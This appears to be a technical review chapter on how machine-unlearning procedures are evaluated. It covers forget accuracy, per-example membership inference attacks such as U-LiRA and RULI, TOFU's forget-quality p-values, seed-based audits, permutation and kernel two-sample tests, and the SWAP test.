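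## Comparing one model's outputs with those of retrained models

Networks with very different weights can give the same outputs, so most testers compare outputs instead of weights. They give an unlearned model and a retrained model the same examples, then compare the models' answers, probabilities or losses.

### Forget accuracy

Forget accuracy usually means the share of the forget set that a model gets right. The target is whatever retrained models score, so a very low value doesn't by itself show thorough removal, as in the invented example with the 5% score.

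Some developers avoid retraining by aiming for a forget-set accuracy equal to the model's accuracy on unseen test data, since a retrained model has seen neither set. This is reasonable when the forget set is a random sample of the training data, but not when it is unusual. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) removed pictures that networks tend to classify correctly only by memorising them. A network retrained without these pictures classified 59.5% of them correctly, compared with 90.7% of the test set, so the test accuracy would have been 31 points too high as a target.

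Cadet and colleagues divided each unlearned model's accuracy on each of the forget, retain and test sets by a retrained model's accuracy on the same set, so a perfect match gives 1. But they also tuned each procedure's settings to bring these accuracies as close as possible to the retrained model's. That is a fair way to compare procedures at their best, but a match reached by tuning is weak evidence of removal, as the first section explained.

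A match with retrained models also means little if there was not much to remove. *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning* (Wichert and Sikdar, 2024) reports that researchers usually pick the forget set at random, and that the unlearned model then tends to be almost the same as the original. Nobody can tell whether such a procedure removed anything or just returned the original weights. When Wichert and Sikdar chose examples with a strong influence on the model, or enlarged the forget set, the unlearned models differed clearly from the retrained ones. A tester can detect this problem by scoring the original model too. If the original gets 91% of the forget set right and retrained models get 90%, forget accuracy cannot show whether unlearning worked.

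### Membership inference on average

Losses contain more information than right and wrong answers. A model usually has a lower loss on examples it trained on, even those it would have labelled correctly without training on them, and membership inference uses this difference. In a common version, the tester takes equal numbers of forget-set examples and unseen examples, trains a simple classifier on the losses of half of them, and measures how often the classifier sorts the other half correctly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, and many researchers treat a result near 50% as a sign of successful unlearning.

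But 50% is the right target only if the same attack on a retrained model also gives 50%. Suppose the forget set consists of unusual scans from one hospital. A network that was not trained on them may still have higher losses on them than on ordinary scans that were also left out of training, so the classifier can separate the two groups. The tester therefore has to run the attack on a retrained model too.

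This kind of attack also applies the same rule to every example, although some examples are much harder than others. A clear picture of a frog may have a low loss in every network, while a blurred one may have a high loss even in networks trained on it. A stronger attack compares an example's loss in one network only with the same example's loss in other networks.

### A separate test for each example

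Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted an existing attack of this kind, LiRA, to unlearning. Their version, U-LiRA, tests an example z as follows:

1. Draw many training sets that include z. Train a model on each, use the unlearning procedure to remove z, and record the resulting model's score on z.
2. Train another model on each of these sets without z, and record its score on z.
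3. Fit a normal distribution to each of the two lists of scores.
4. Score the model under test on z, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

For an image classifier, the score is φ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, 88% gives about 2, and 98% gives about 4. If the model under test has score s, the ratio is

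Λ = N(s; μ_u, σ_u²) / N(s; μ_r, σ_r²),

where u stands for unlearned models and r for retrained ones. A value above 1 favours the explanation that the model is an unlearned one. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability of that explanation is now Λ/(1 + Λ). For a perfect unlearning procedure, the two distributions are the same, so Λ is always 1.

As an invented example, take an easy picture and a hard one. Retrained models' scores average 4 on the easy picture and 0 on the hard one. Unlearned models average 2 on both. All four distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The model under test scores 2.5 on both pictures. On the easy picture,

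Λ = exp((1.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e ≈ 2.7,

so the probability that the model is an unlearned one is 73%. On the hard picture, Λ = exp((2.5² − 0.5²)/2) = e³ ≈ 20, which gives 95%.

The unlearned models are too unsure about one picture and too confident about the other. These errors cancel in the average score, which is 2 for both kinds of model, so a test that compared averages over the two pictures would find no difference. The best single cut-off for both pictures would classify only 64% of scores correctly, while a separate cut-off for each picture would classify 84% correctly.

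A large Λ shows that the procedure leaves a recognisable mark on how the model handles z. The mark may be a trace of the example or damage done while removing it. The test also depends on how well the tester knows the two distributions. The estimate of a standard deviation is typically off by about 24% with ten models of each kind, and by about 6% with 128.

### What the average tests had missed

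Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They made 40 unlearned models from each network, each time removing a different random 200 pictures from one class. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best average attack were right more than 78% of the time. The two most successful procedures were SCRUB, which trains the model's outputs to differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set, and ℓ1-sparse, which pushes many weights towards zero while training on the retain set. The average attack's accuracy fell below 55% against these two procedures, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the average attack. The two attacks ranked the procedures in a similar order, so an attack that needs little computation may help a developer choose between procedures even when it cannot show that any of them worked.

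Unlearning also made some pictures easier to identify as former training data. With NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, U-LiRA's confidence increased for nearly 70% of the *retained* pictures in that class.

Whether a single model passed the test depended on chance. For one picture, Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of their training batches. The U-LiRA attack's average estimate of the probability that the picture had been in the training data was above 90%, but its estimate was below 60% for 20 of the models, and it misclassified ten of them. A developer could therefore release a model that passes the test on this picture even though most models from the same procedure would fail it.

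Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 they had written, including invented private facts, false answers and random strings. They made 20 models with the extra examples and 20 without, each trained on the data in a different order. After unlearning, U-LiRA was still at least 80% accurate on the private facts and false answers. One unlearning procedure, which continued training on the retained data, hid the random strings well after two passes, but by the tenth they were as easy to identify as before unlearning. They attribute this kind of failure to unlearning that goes too far and makes the losses conspicuously large.

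However, two procedures resisted U-LiRA when Cadet and colleagues made 640 models to run it against the leading procedures in their benchmark. One resets the weights with the smallest gradients, and the other transposes the network's convolution filters before further training. The researchers warn that such results are only as reliable as the attacks used in the tests.

Naderloui and colleagues proposed a stronger attack, RULI, which measures privacy and efficacy separately. Privacy depends on whether someone with the unlearned model can distinguish a removed example from one that was never in the training data. Efficacy depends on whether the unlearned model treats a removed example the way a retrained model would. U-LiRA uses retrained models as the reference for both. But unlearning can change a model's outputs even on examples it never trained on, so retrained models are the wrong reference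 for privacy. For privacy, RULI uses models trained without the example that then unlearned other data.

Naderloui and colleagues also replaced random forget sets with harder ones. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures that networks memorise heavily with 600 that networks barely memorise. The table gives the share of removed pictures that the privacy attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the pictures that were never in the training data. The last column gives the difference from retraining in forget accuracy on the mixed set.

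| Procedure | Random forget set | Memorised pictures in the mixed set | Accuracy gap, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-sparse | 1% | 1.9% | 4 points |
| SCRUB | 3% | 8.5% | 7.5 points |
| GA+ | 7% | 22.8% | 7.75 points |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 18.5% | 15.5 points |

GA+ is gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set. Its accuracy gap is almost the same as SCRUB's, but the attack flagged 22.8% of the pictures GA+ had removed, nearly three times the 8.5% it flagged for SCRUB. It flagged only 1% of the other pictures, so a flag is about 23 times as likely for a picture GA+ had removed. These figures come from one training and unlearning run per setting. Over ten runs, the attack flagged 11.8% of the pictures SCRUB had removed.

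The privacy and efficacy attacks can give different results for the same procedure. Over ten runs with ℓ1-sparse, the privacy attack was only 54.4% accurate on the memorised pictures, but the efficacy attack distinguished unlearned from retrained outputs with 81.1% accuracy. In a separate comparison, the ℓ1-sparse model's forget accuracy was 57.5%, within two points of retraining, but its accuracy on memorised pictures in the *retain* set was 45.1%, compared with 96.2% for retraining. The procedure had therefore damaged performance on pictures it was supposed to leave unaffected. Damage like this could account for much of the efficacy attack's success, so that success does not show that the forget set left a trace.

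The memorised pictures were deliberately chosen as hard cases, so the results do not describe a typical deletion request. RULI also needed 90 extra models for each image experiment. Naderloui and colleagues tested it on two small language models that had unlearned sequences of seven tokens, and the efficacy attack was 85 to 90% accurate. However, they think per-example attacks may be impractical for large language models.

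### TOFU and its single retrained model

Tests of language models often use far fewer retrained models. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark of invented authors mentioned earlier, which has 20 questions about each of 200 authors. The developer fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10% of the data). The retrained model, called the retain model, is the same base model fine-tuned only on the other authors.

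Forget quality, the benchmark's main measure of removal, starts from a truth ratio for each question about the removed authors:

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) / P(right answer)^(1/length).

Length is measured in tokens. The right answer is a paraphrase because training on the original wording makes that wording unusually probable. If an author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might be the same sentence with the genre changed to "Romance". A model that knows the answer usually has a ratio well below 1.

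The tester then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retain model, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any value x, each model has some share of questions with a truth ratio of at most x. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares over all x. With n questions, the p-value is approximately

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²),

a formula that *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) also gives, with values above 1 counted as 1. The p-value is the forget quality, and a high value counts as success. *DP2Unlearning* (2025), for instance, takes any value of at least 0.05 as a sign of good forgetting.

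This treats a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none. The smaller the forget set, the easier it is to pass:

| Forget set | Questions | p-value when D = 0.2 | Largest D that passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

The same gap of 20 percentage points counts as a success with 40 questions and a clear failure with 200. Results for real models also depend on the size of the question set. Maini and colleagues tested a model before any unlearning and got p-values of about 10⁻¹⁹ for the 10% set and 0.0005 for the 1% set. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), the negative logarithm of forget quality for a newer model before unlearning is 20.8 for the 10% set and 2.9 for the 1% set.

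A pass is weak evidence of forgetting if procedures that leave the material in the model often pass too, by the rule in the first section. If they pass half the time, a pass is at most twice as likely when the material is gone as when it remains. A higher passing score also doesn't mean better forgetting. Forget quality is a p-value, and p-values vary so much by chance that a score of 0.9 is not much better evidence than one of 0.3. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes forget quality as highly sensitive and often very low, and reports it only in an appendix.

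The test also doesn't account for which truth ratio belongs to which question. If an unlearned model could answer the questions about one author that the retain model happened to guess well, but could no longer answer those about another, the two lists could still match perfectly. The test also treats the lists as independent samples, even though both models answer the same questions. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, which makes the lists more alike than independent samples would be, so the p-values are probably too high.

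A low forget quality can also mislead. Maini and colleagues compared their retain models with the base model, which had never seen any of the authors. They report that the test could not distinguish the two on the forget set, but the p-values for the three sizes were 0.003, 0.03 and 0.17, the first two of which are below 0.05. The base model differs from a retain model because it has not learned how the benchmark's answers are written, so failing the test doesn't prove that anything about the removed authors remains. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that produces gibberish may score well by making right and wrong answers equally improbable, and they rely on a separate score for general usefulness to detect such models.

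Each comparison uses only one retain model, so the p-value reflects variation between questions but not between training seeds. With enough questions, the test would distinguish any two retain models whose truth ratios differ even slightly. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio partly because raw probabilities can differ between retain models with different seeds. They also compared three retain models, trained on 90, 95 and 99% of the data, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on the forget questions that each pair shared. These results are reassuring, but they come from only three models, and two of the three comparisons could have used at most 40 questions.

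Training hundreds of language models has been considered too expensive, but retraining for the TOFU benchmark means only repeating the fine-tuning. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU took about ten minutes, and the retain baseline used four seeds. At that speed, ten retain models would take less than two hours. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), retain models with different seeds gave roughly similar likelihoods to the same answers, so even a modest number of them could show how far an unlearned model lies outside their normal range.

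### Checking the test on a retrained model first

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) first check whether a membership test gives the right answer for a model that has certainly not trained on the forget set. They fine-tuned the language models Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 records from either ArxivMIA or BookMIA. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same base model without 200 of those records, using three seeds for each combination of model and dataset.

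Their membership score for a record is its loss divided by its loss under the base model. They summarise the scores with the AUC, which is the probability that a random record from one group scores higher than a random record from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the score cannot separate the forget set from a comparison group of supposedly unseen records. Values near 0 and near 1 both mean strong separation, because an attacker can reverse the rule. Gulati and Wunder accept a test only if exact retraining gives an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55.

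| Dataset and comparison group | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, original | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, original | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, matched | not tested | 0.523 |

The test passed this check on ArxivMIA and failed it on BookMIA. Someone who used BookMIA without the check would have concluded that exact retraining had not removed the records. They would also have judged an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.5 successful, although it behaved quite differently from a retrained one.

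The likely cause is the choice of comparison records. Both datasets sort texts by whether they were probably in a model's *pretraining* data. Gulati and Wunder took the forget and retain sets from the "probably in" group and the original comparison records from the "probably not" group. In BookMIA, these groups come from different populations of books. When they instead used "probably in" records that they had kept out of fine-tuning, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They ran this comparison only after seeing the failure, and only for one model. The base models' AUCs of about 0.46 on both datasets had not revealed the problem, which appeared only after fine-tuning on the retain set.

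The next step is to measure how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. Gulati and Wunder define the targeted shift as

(L_new − L_original) / (L_retrained − L_original),

where L is the average loss on the forget set. A value of 0 means no change from the original fine-tuned model, and 1 means the same change as exact retraining. The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds.

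| Treatment | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Null refit: same data, new random choices | 0.001 ± 0.014 | −0.008 ± 0.018 |
| Routine update: further training on 200 new records | 0.132 ± 0.009 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |
| Exact retraining | 1 | 1 |
| Exact retraining, then the routine update | 0.911 ± 0.007 | 0.947 ± 0.006 |

The null refit shows that the training seed had almost no effect on average loss in this setting. Individual records may vary more, as single pictures did in Jordan's experiments. The routine update deleted nothing, yet it produced 13% of the full shift on ArxivMIA. A developer who updates a model regularly could mistake such a shift for partial forgetting. The scale is slightly uncertain because retraining on fewer records took 150 steps instead of 186, so some of the full shift may come from the shorter training.

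To pass the audit, an unlearned model must meet all of these criteria:

- The membership AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The targeted shift is at least 0.5 on the forget set, and the change on the retain set is at most 0.2 on the same scale.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by no more than 10% on the retain set or on unseen text.
- The unlearning run finishes without numerical failure.

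Gulati and Wunder apply the criteria to each seed separately. On ArxivMIA with Llama, exact retraining passed with all three seeds. They also tested three approximate procedures: SCRUB, a version of NPO with training on the retain set, and gradient ascent alternating with training on the retain set. No tested configuration of these three passed.

Membership inference alone would have given a different result. At four of seven strengths of the gradient ascent procedure, the average AUC was within the accepted range, but perplexity on the retain set had risen by a factor of between 13 and 49 million. On BookMIA with the matched comparison group, an aggressive version reached an AUC of 0.501, closer to 0.5 than exact retraining did, but the model collapsed with two of the three seeds. Averaging over seeds can also mislead. One setting met the shift and perplexity limits on average, but only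 one of its three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

The audit can also reject good models by chance. With 200 forget records and 300 comparison records, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.026 when the groups do not differ. A perfectly unlearned model would fall outside the accepted range about 6% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would do so about 16% of the time. Gulati and Wunder reduce the harm from these chance failures by calling a setting inconclusive if some seeds pass and others fail. They describe their limits as engineering tolerances, not as a statistical test of equivalence.

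The results cover three seeds, models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and fine-tuning that trains only small added sets of weights, so they do not show that the three procedures always fail. The forget records were probably also in the base models' pretraining data, so the audit covers only what fine-tuning added. The membership criterion uses one average score, which can miss the differences between individual examples that U-LiRA and RULI detect.

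Gulati and Wunder separately tested whether someone with both the original and the retrained model could identify the deleted records. The two best methods almost always ranked deleted records above retained ones, with AUCs above 0.99. But if one record is deleted for every 100 retained, they project that 37% to 79% of the records these methods flag would have been deleted. For example, if a method catches 95% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of retained ones, it would flag 0.95 deleted records for every retained one, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

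### Only the prompts and attacks tried

Suppose a tester puts 400 randomly chosen questions to an unlearned model and none of the answers reveals the removed material. With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.75% of such questions would reveal it. This limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way, not to questions in another language, prompts that supply half of the removed text, or wording optimised to extract the removed text. Attackers choose prompts that work, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against them.

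A model's outputs can also match those of retrained models while its internal features still distinguish the forgotten material. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) warns that accuracy-based tests can therefore give a false sense of security.

Membership tests have a similar limit. A score near chance means that one attack failed. Gulati and Wunder note that a stronger attack, or one that tries to reconstruct or extract the data, might still succeed. A tester needs to check that an attack works on the original model before relying on its failure on the unlearned one, but this check is not sufficient. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the average attack did about as well as U-LiRA on the original models and did worse only after unlearning.

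## Comparing populations of unlearned and retrained models

An unlearned model can resemble a retrained one by chance. Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA could fail on one unlearned model and succeed on the next, although the same procedure produced both. To judge the procedure, a tester can run it many times, retrain many times, and compare the two groups of models with a two-sample test.

### Shuffling the labels

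Suppose a tester has four unlearned models, with forget accuracies of 58, 60, 61 and 62%, and four retrained models, with 63, 64, 65 and 67%. The averages are 4.5 points apart. If all eight models came from the same distribution, every way of labeling four of them "unlearned" and four "retrained" would be equally likely. Of the 70 possible labelings, only the real one and its reverse give a gap of at least 4.5 points, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

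This permutation test works with any measure of difference and makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Larger groups have too many arrangements to list, so a computer tries B random shuffles. If c of them give a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + c)/(B + 1).

In this example the tester shuffles whole models, so the test compares two ways of making models. A tester with only one model of each kind could shuffle the models' answers to individual questions instead, but that would only show whether those two models differ, and even two retrained models usually do. In the earlier invented example, the lowest and highest of the ten retrained models scored 61% and 67%. If each had answered 2,000 different questions, a standard test would find a difference between them with p below 0.0001, even though neither had seen the forget set.

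### How many retrained models a test needs

A developer releases one unlearned model, so the tester often has a single candidate to compare with K retrained models. If the candidate came from the reference distribution, its score would be equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value therefore cannot be below 1/(K + 1), even when the candidate has the most extreme score. A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 retrained models, or 39 if unusually high and unusually low scores both count against the candidate. Asking each model more questions makes the scores more precise but does not change this limit.

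The limit is much lower when the tester also has several unlearned models:

| Retrained models (K) | Smallest p-value, one unlearned model | Smallest p-value, K unlearned models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.000005 |
| 19 | 0.05 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |

These values are one-sided. The last column supports a conclusion about the unlearning procedure, not about the released model. The tester must also start each unlearning run from a different original model, because five unlearned models made from one original share its peculiarities, so their labels are not freely interchangeable with those of five independent retrained models.

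With one candidate and few retrained models, a tester can get a smaller p-value by assuming a shape for the reference distribution. In the invented example, the original model scored about nineteen standard deviations above the mean of the ten retrained models. Ranking it against them gives p = 0.09, while assuming that retrained scores are normally distributed gives a p-value far below one in a million. The assumption does little harm when the gap is that large and the scores vary smoothly, but it can mislead when retrained models fall into clusters, as they did in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

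### Estimating ε in the NeurIPS competition

A population of models also lets researchers estimate ε, which bounds how far unlearned models differ from retrained ones. Triantafillou and colleagues used this method to score the entries in the competition on forgetting faces. For each picture in the forget set, they recorded the probability that every unlearned and every retrained model assigned to the correct label, on the same logarithmic scale as U-LiRA. They then looked for the rule that best separated the two groups. Some rules used one cut-off and others used two, because some unlearning procedures produced a narrow peak of scores inside the wider spread of the retrained models' scores.

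Let a be the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The rule labels a fraction 1 − a of unlearned models "unlearned", and (ε, δ)-unlearning allows this to be at most e^ε b + δ. The same argument applies to the label "retrained". Rearranging the two inequalities gives

ε ≥ max{ ln[(1 − δ − a)/b], ln[(1 − δ − b)/a] }.

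If a = 20%, b = 10% and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08. The organisers kept the largest estimate of ε for each picture and turned it into points, halving the points for every extra 0.5 of ε. They averaged the points over the forget set. The final score was this average multiplied by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to a retrained model's, measured once on the retain set and once on the test set.

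Estimating ε takes many models because the formula divides by an error rate. If a rule separates ten unlearned from ten retrained models perfectly, the measured error rates are zero and the raw estimate of ε is infinite. But each true error rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), so the result shows only that ε is at least 1.05. With 512 models of each kind, perfect separation shows that ε is at least 5.1 at the same confidence level. Choosing the best of many cut-offs using the same models on which its errors are measured also inflates the estimate. The organisers found that this did not change the ranking of the procedures.

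The paper compares several ways to reduce the computation required. The statistically cleanest version repeats the evaluation 20 times, each time with 1,024 new unlearned models and 1,024 new retrained ones, which gives 20 independent scores and a confidence interval. The table shows what each version needs to evaluate one unlearning procedure.

| Version | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs |
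|---|---|---|---|
| All models fresh | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Original and retrained models reused | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| One original model | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| As run in the competition | 1 | 512 | 512 |

The first two versions gave similar scores and the same ranking. When every run started from the same original model, one leading entry that added no noise of its own scored too low. Its unlearned models were probably too close together to cover the spread of the retrained ones. This fits the finding by Lanyon and colleagues that some procedures depend heavily on the original model.

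Several of the leading entries beat five established procedures on both forgetting and the final score. The entry with the best forgetting score pruned 99% of the network's weights before repairing it, and its score fell more than any other entry's when the organisers took accuracy into account. Forget accuracy was a poor substitute for the estimate of ε, since procedures whose forget accuracy differed from that of retraining by similar amounts could have very different forgetting scores. The organisers caution that entrants developed their methods to improve this particular score, while the older procedures may have been designed for other goals.

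The organisers acknowledge that an evaluation requiring much more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning. The extra computation would be acceptable if one evaluation covered many later deletion requests. To see how well results carry over, the organisers ran the procedures, with little or no adjustment, on a dataset of handwritten characters. Some of the leading entries still beat the older procedures, but others did not. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good result on one forget set will hold for the next.

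### Genuine retraining can fail the test

A two-sample test with enough models will also detect differences that have nothing to do with the forget set. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton demonstrate this in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for ten passes, in batches of 128 images, and tried to make it forget ten images chosen at random. They made 5,000 models of each kind, divided them into ten groups of 500, and represented each model as a list of ten numbers. They ran every test once per group, so a rejection rate of 0.4 means the test rejected in four of the ten groups.

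One of their measures is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity k, which is 1 for two identical models and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are two different unlearned models and y and y′ two different retrained ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the unlearned and retrained models have identical distributions, models resemble the other group as much as their own, and the estimated maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. MMD tests for exact equality, which corresponds to ε = 0. To allow a small difference, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton estimated the hockey-stick divergence, which is zero whenever the two distributions satisfy the guarantee with δ = 0 and the chosen ε.

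They tested simplified versions of four unlearning procedures. They also tested two groups of models trained from scratch without the ten pictures, one with batches of 256 and one with five passes instead of ten. These are the rejection rates against standard retraining:

| Models tested | MMD, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning of units active on the forget set | 1.0 | 0.1 |
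| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Random labels | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, larger batches | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Retrained, half as many passes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At ε = 0, the MMD test rejected all the models, including the retrained ones. Even with an allowance of ε = 0.1, it rejected models whose training recipe differed slightly: those with half as many passes in every group, and those with larger batches in four groups. At that setting it never rejected the random-label models, which had trained on the ten pictures, so treating rejection as proof of leftover data would have identified the wrong models.

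This is probably because ten ordinary pictures have very little influence among about 45,000, while halving the length of training changes the whole network. The published comparisons do not include the original model, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between unlearned and retrained models was due to the ten pictures.

Ten groups also give imprecise rates. Four rejections out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, and none out of ten with a rate of up to 31%. At ε = 0.1, the false-alarm rate could also exceed 5%. Shuffling the labels simulates two identical distributions, so it ensures a rate of at most 5% only for ε = 0, but two distributions can differ and still satisfy the guarantee at ε = 0.1.

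Ribero (2026) writes in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that none of the approximate procedures met the strict standard. That is correct for ε = 0, but at ε = 0.1 the test detected no violations for random labels and almost none for pruning and SSD. The article also describes auditors who can only query a system and analyse its outputs. The experiment does not show that such an audit would work on one released system, because it used thousands of separately trained models as samples.

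### Allowing any valid way of retraining

The strict test compares unlearned models with models retrained using a single recipe, although a developer who retrained could have chosen another. To allow for this, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton suggest the null hypothesis that the unlearned models have the same distribution as models retrained on the retain set by *some* valid procedure. This null hypothesis is composite, meaning that it covers many distributions. To reject it, a tester must show that the distribution of unlearned models matches none of them. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton describe a practical test of this kind as an open problem.

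A tester can handle a short list of recipes by running a separate test against each one and rejecting only if every test rejects. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if one of the listed recipes is right, the test against it wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, and the whole procedure cannot reject more often than that test does. But the tester must retrain a separate population of models for each recipe, and each added recipe makes rejection harder.

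The full set of valid recipes has no natural boundary. If the comparison allowed all of them, including those with unusual step sizes, data orders and stopping points, the developer could pick a recipe afterwards, as in the argument from forging. The developer therefore has to fix a list of recipes before anyone examines the unlearned models, and someone else has to agree that a developer would really have used the recipes on it.

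### Closer to the retrained model or to the original

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton propose a different remedy, a test with three populations: original, unlearned and retrained models. Its null hypothesis is

MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original).

The test estimates both squared distances and divides their difference by its standard error. It rejects if the unlearned models are significantly closer to the original ones. Both groups trained from scratch passed, with no rejections in ten, and random labels also passed. Further training, pruning and SSD failed in all ten groups. Ribero stresses that the procedures were simplified, so the results do not show how the methods would rank as developers would use them.

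The test no longer rejects genuine retraining, but it is a weak requirement that unlearned models be closer to the retrained models than to the originals. Suppose the original models lie at 0 on a line and the retrained models at 10. Unlearned models at 5.1 pass, although almost half of the forget set's effect remains, and so do models at 19, which are far past the retrained models. In the invented example with multiple-choice questions, the damaged model that scored 5% would pass if the tester measured distance by score, because its score is 59 points from the retrained models' average and 94 from the original model's.

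The test can also be too strict. Pruning and SSD failed it in every group, yet the test at ε = 0.1 found a difference from retraining in only one group of ten. If a forget set has little influence, the original and retrained models are almost the same, and an unlearned model can be very close to both. The unlearned model then fails because it is slightly nearer to the original, even if no one could gain anything from the difference.

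Under this null hypothesis, an unlearning procedure passes unless the test detects a difference, so a small sample also helps the developer. Suppose that with 500 models of each kind the difference is typically five standard errors, so the test nearly always rejects. With ten models of each kind, the same difference is only about 0.7 standard errors, and the procedure passes about five times in six.

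Reversing the null hypothesis, as in an equivalence test, would shift that burden to the developer. To deal with partial forgetting, the tester could require the remaining distance to be less than, for example, a tenth of the distance between the original and retrained models. The limit could also be the distance between two populations retrained by equally acceptable recipes, such as batches of 128 and 256. The unlearned models could then differ from the retrained ones by no more than an ordinary choice of batch size would cause. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton did not test any of these versions.

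### Swapping the forget set and the test set

A membership attack can succeed against a retrained model when the forget set differs from the comparison data, as Gulati and Wunder found with BookMIA. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) removes this bias by running the evaluation twice. The tester picks a forget set F and a test set T of equal size. In the first run, the original model trains on the retain set and F, and the developer unlearns F. In the second, a new original model trains on the retain set and T, and the developer unlearns T. In both runs, the attacker tries to tell the unlearned examples from those in the other set.

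Tu and colleagues call this the SWAP test. The attacker's advantage in one run is the share of unlearned examples that the attack flags minus the share of unused examples it flags. Suppose an attack on retrained models flags 70% of F and 50% of T, only because F is unusual. The advantage is 20 points in the first run and −20 in the second. Retraining uses only the retain set, so the models in both runs have the same distribution and the two advantages cancel exactly.

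Now suppose that an approximate procedure leaves a trace that raises the flagging rate of unlearned examples by 10 points. The attack flags 80% of F and 50% of T in the first run, and 70% of F and 60% of T in the second. The advantages are 30 and −10 points, which average to 10, the size of the trace. Two unrelated random splits would not give this protection. Tu and colleagues prove that for almost any two such splits, some simple attacker has a perfect advantage against every procedure, including retraining, just by recognising which examples belong to which set.

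Tu and colleagues defined unlearning quality as 1 minus the advantage of the strongest attack they had tried. On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993, SSD 0.888, and doing nothing 0.587. Two procedures that changed only the final layer scored slightly below doing nothing. The score for doing nothing shows that these attacks were weak, which Tu and colleagues acknowledge. Because doing nothing already scored 0.587, SSD's 0.888 was only 74% of the way from doing nothing to retraining.

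An ordinary membership score in the same study ranked SSD last, below even no unlearning at all. Tu and colleagues support their own ranking by noting that SSD was the newest method they tested, but a method's publication date is weak evidence that it works.

They also prove that (ε, δ)-unlearning guarantees a quality of at least

4(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1.

The formula's lower bound on quality is above zero only if ε is less than about 1.1. The experiment used models trained with differential privacy at ε = 50, 150 and 600, where the formula guarantees nothing. Quality rose as ε fell, as expected, but the experiment could not test the bound.

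The SWAP test works without a retrained model because the correct result for retraining is known to be zero. It requires a second original model trained on different data, so an outsider with only one released model cannot run it. It suits a developer who wants to evaluate a procedure in advance, provided the developer is free to train on the comparison data.

### Computational unlearning

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) defines unlearning through a game like those cryptographers often use to define security. An attacker receives either an unlearned model or a "mirror" model, retrained without the forget set, and has to say which it is. A procedure achieves computational unlearning if no attacker can beat random guessing by more than a negligible amount.

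The study built attackers from membership scores and from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. These attackers could distinguish unlearned models from mirror models for a representative range of existing procedures. Procedures based on differential privacy can meet the definition, but only with what the study calls an "extreme utility collapse".

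The study also proves that no deterministic procedure can meet the definition if training is unpredictable enough. In the simplest case, an attacker who also has the original model and the forget set can run the unlearning procedure and check whether the result is identical to the model they received. If it is, that model is almost certainly the unlearned one, because retraining would hardly ever produce exactly the same weights.

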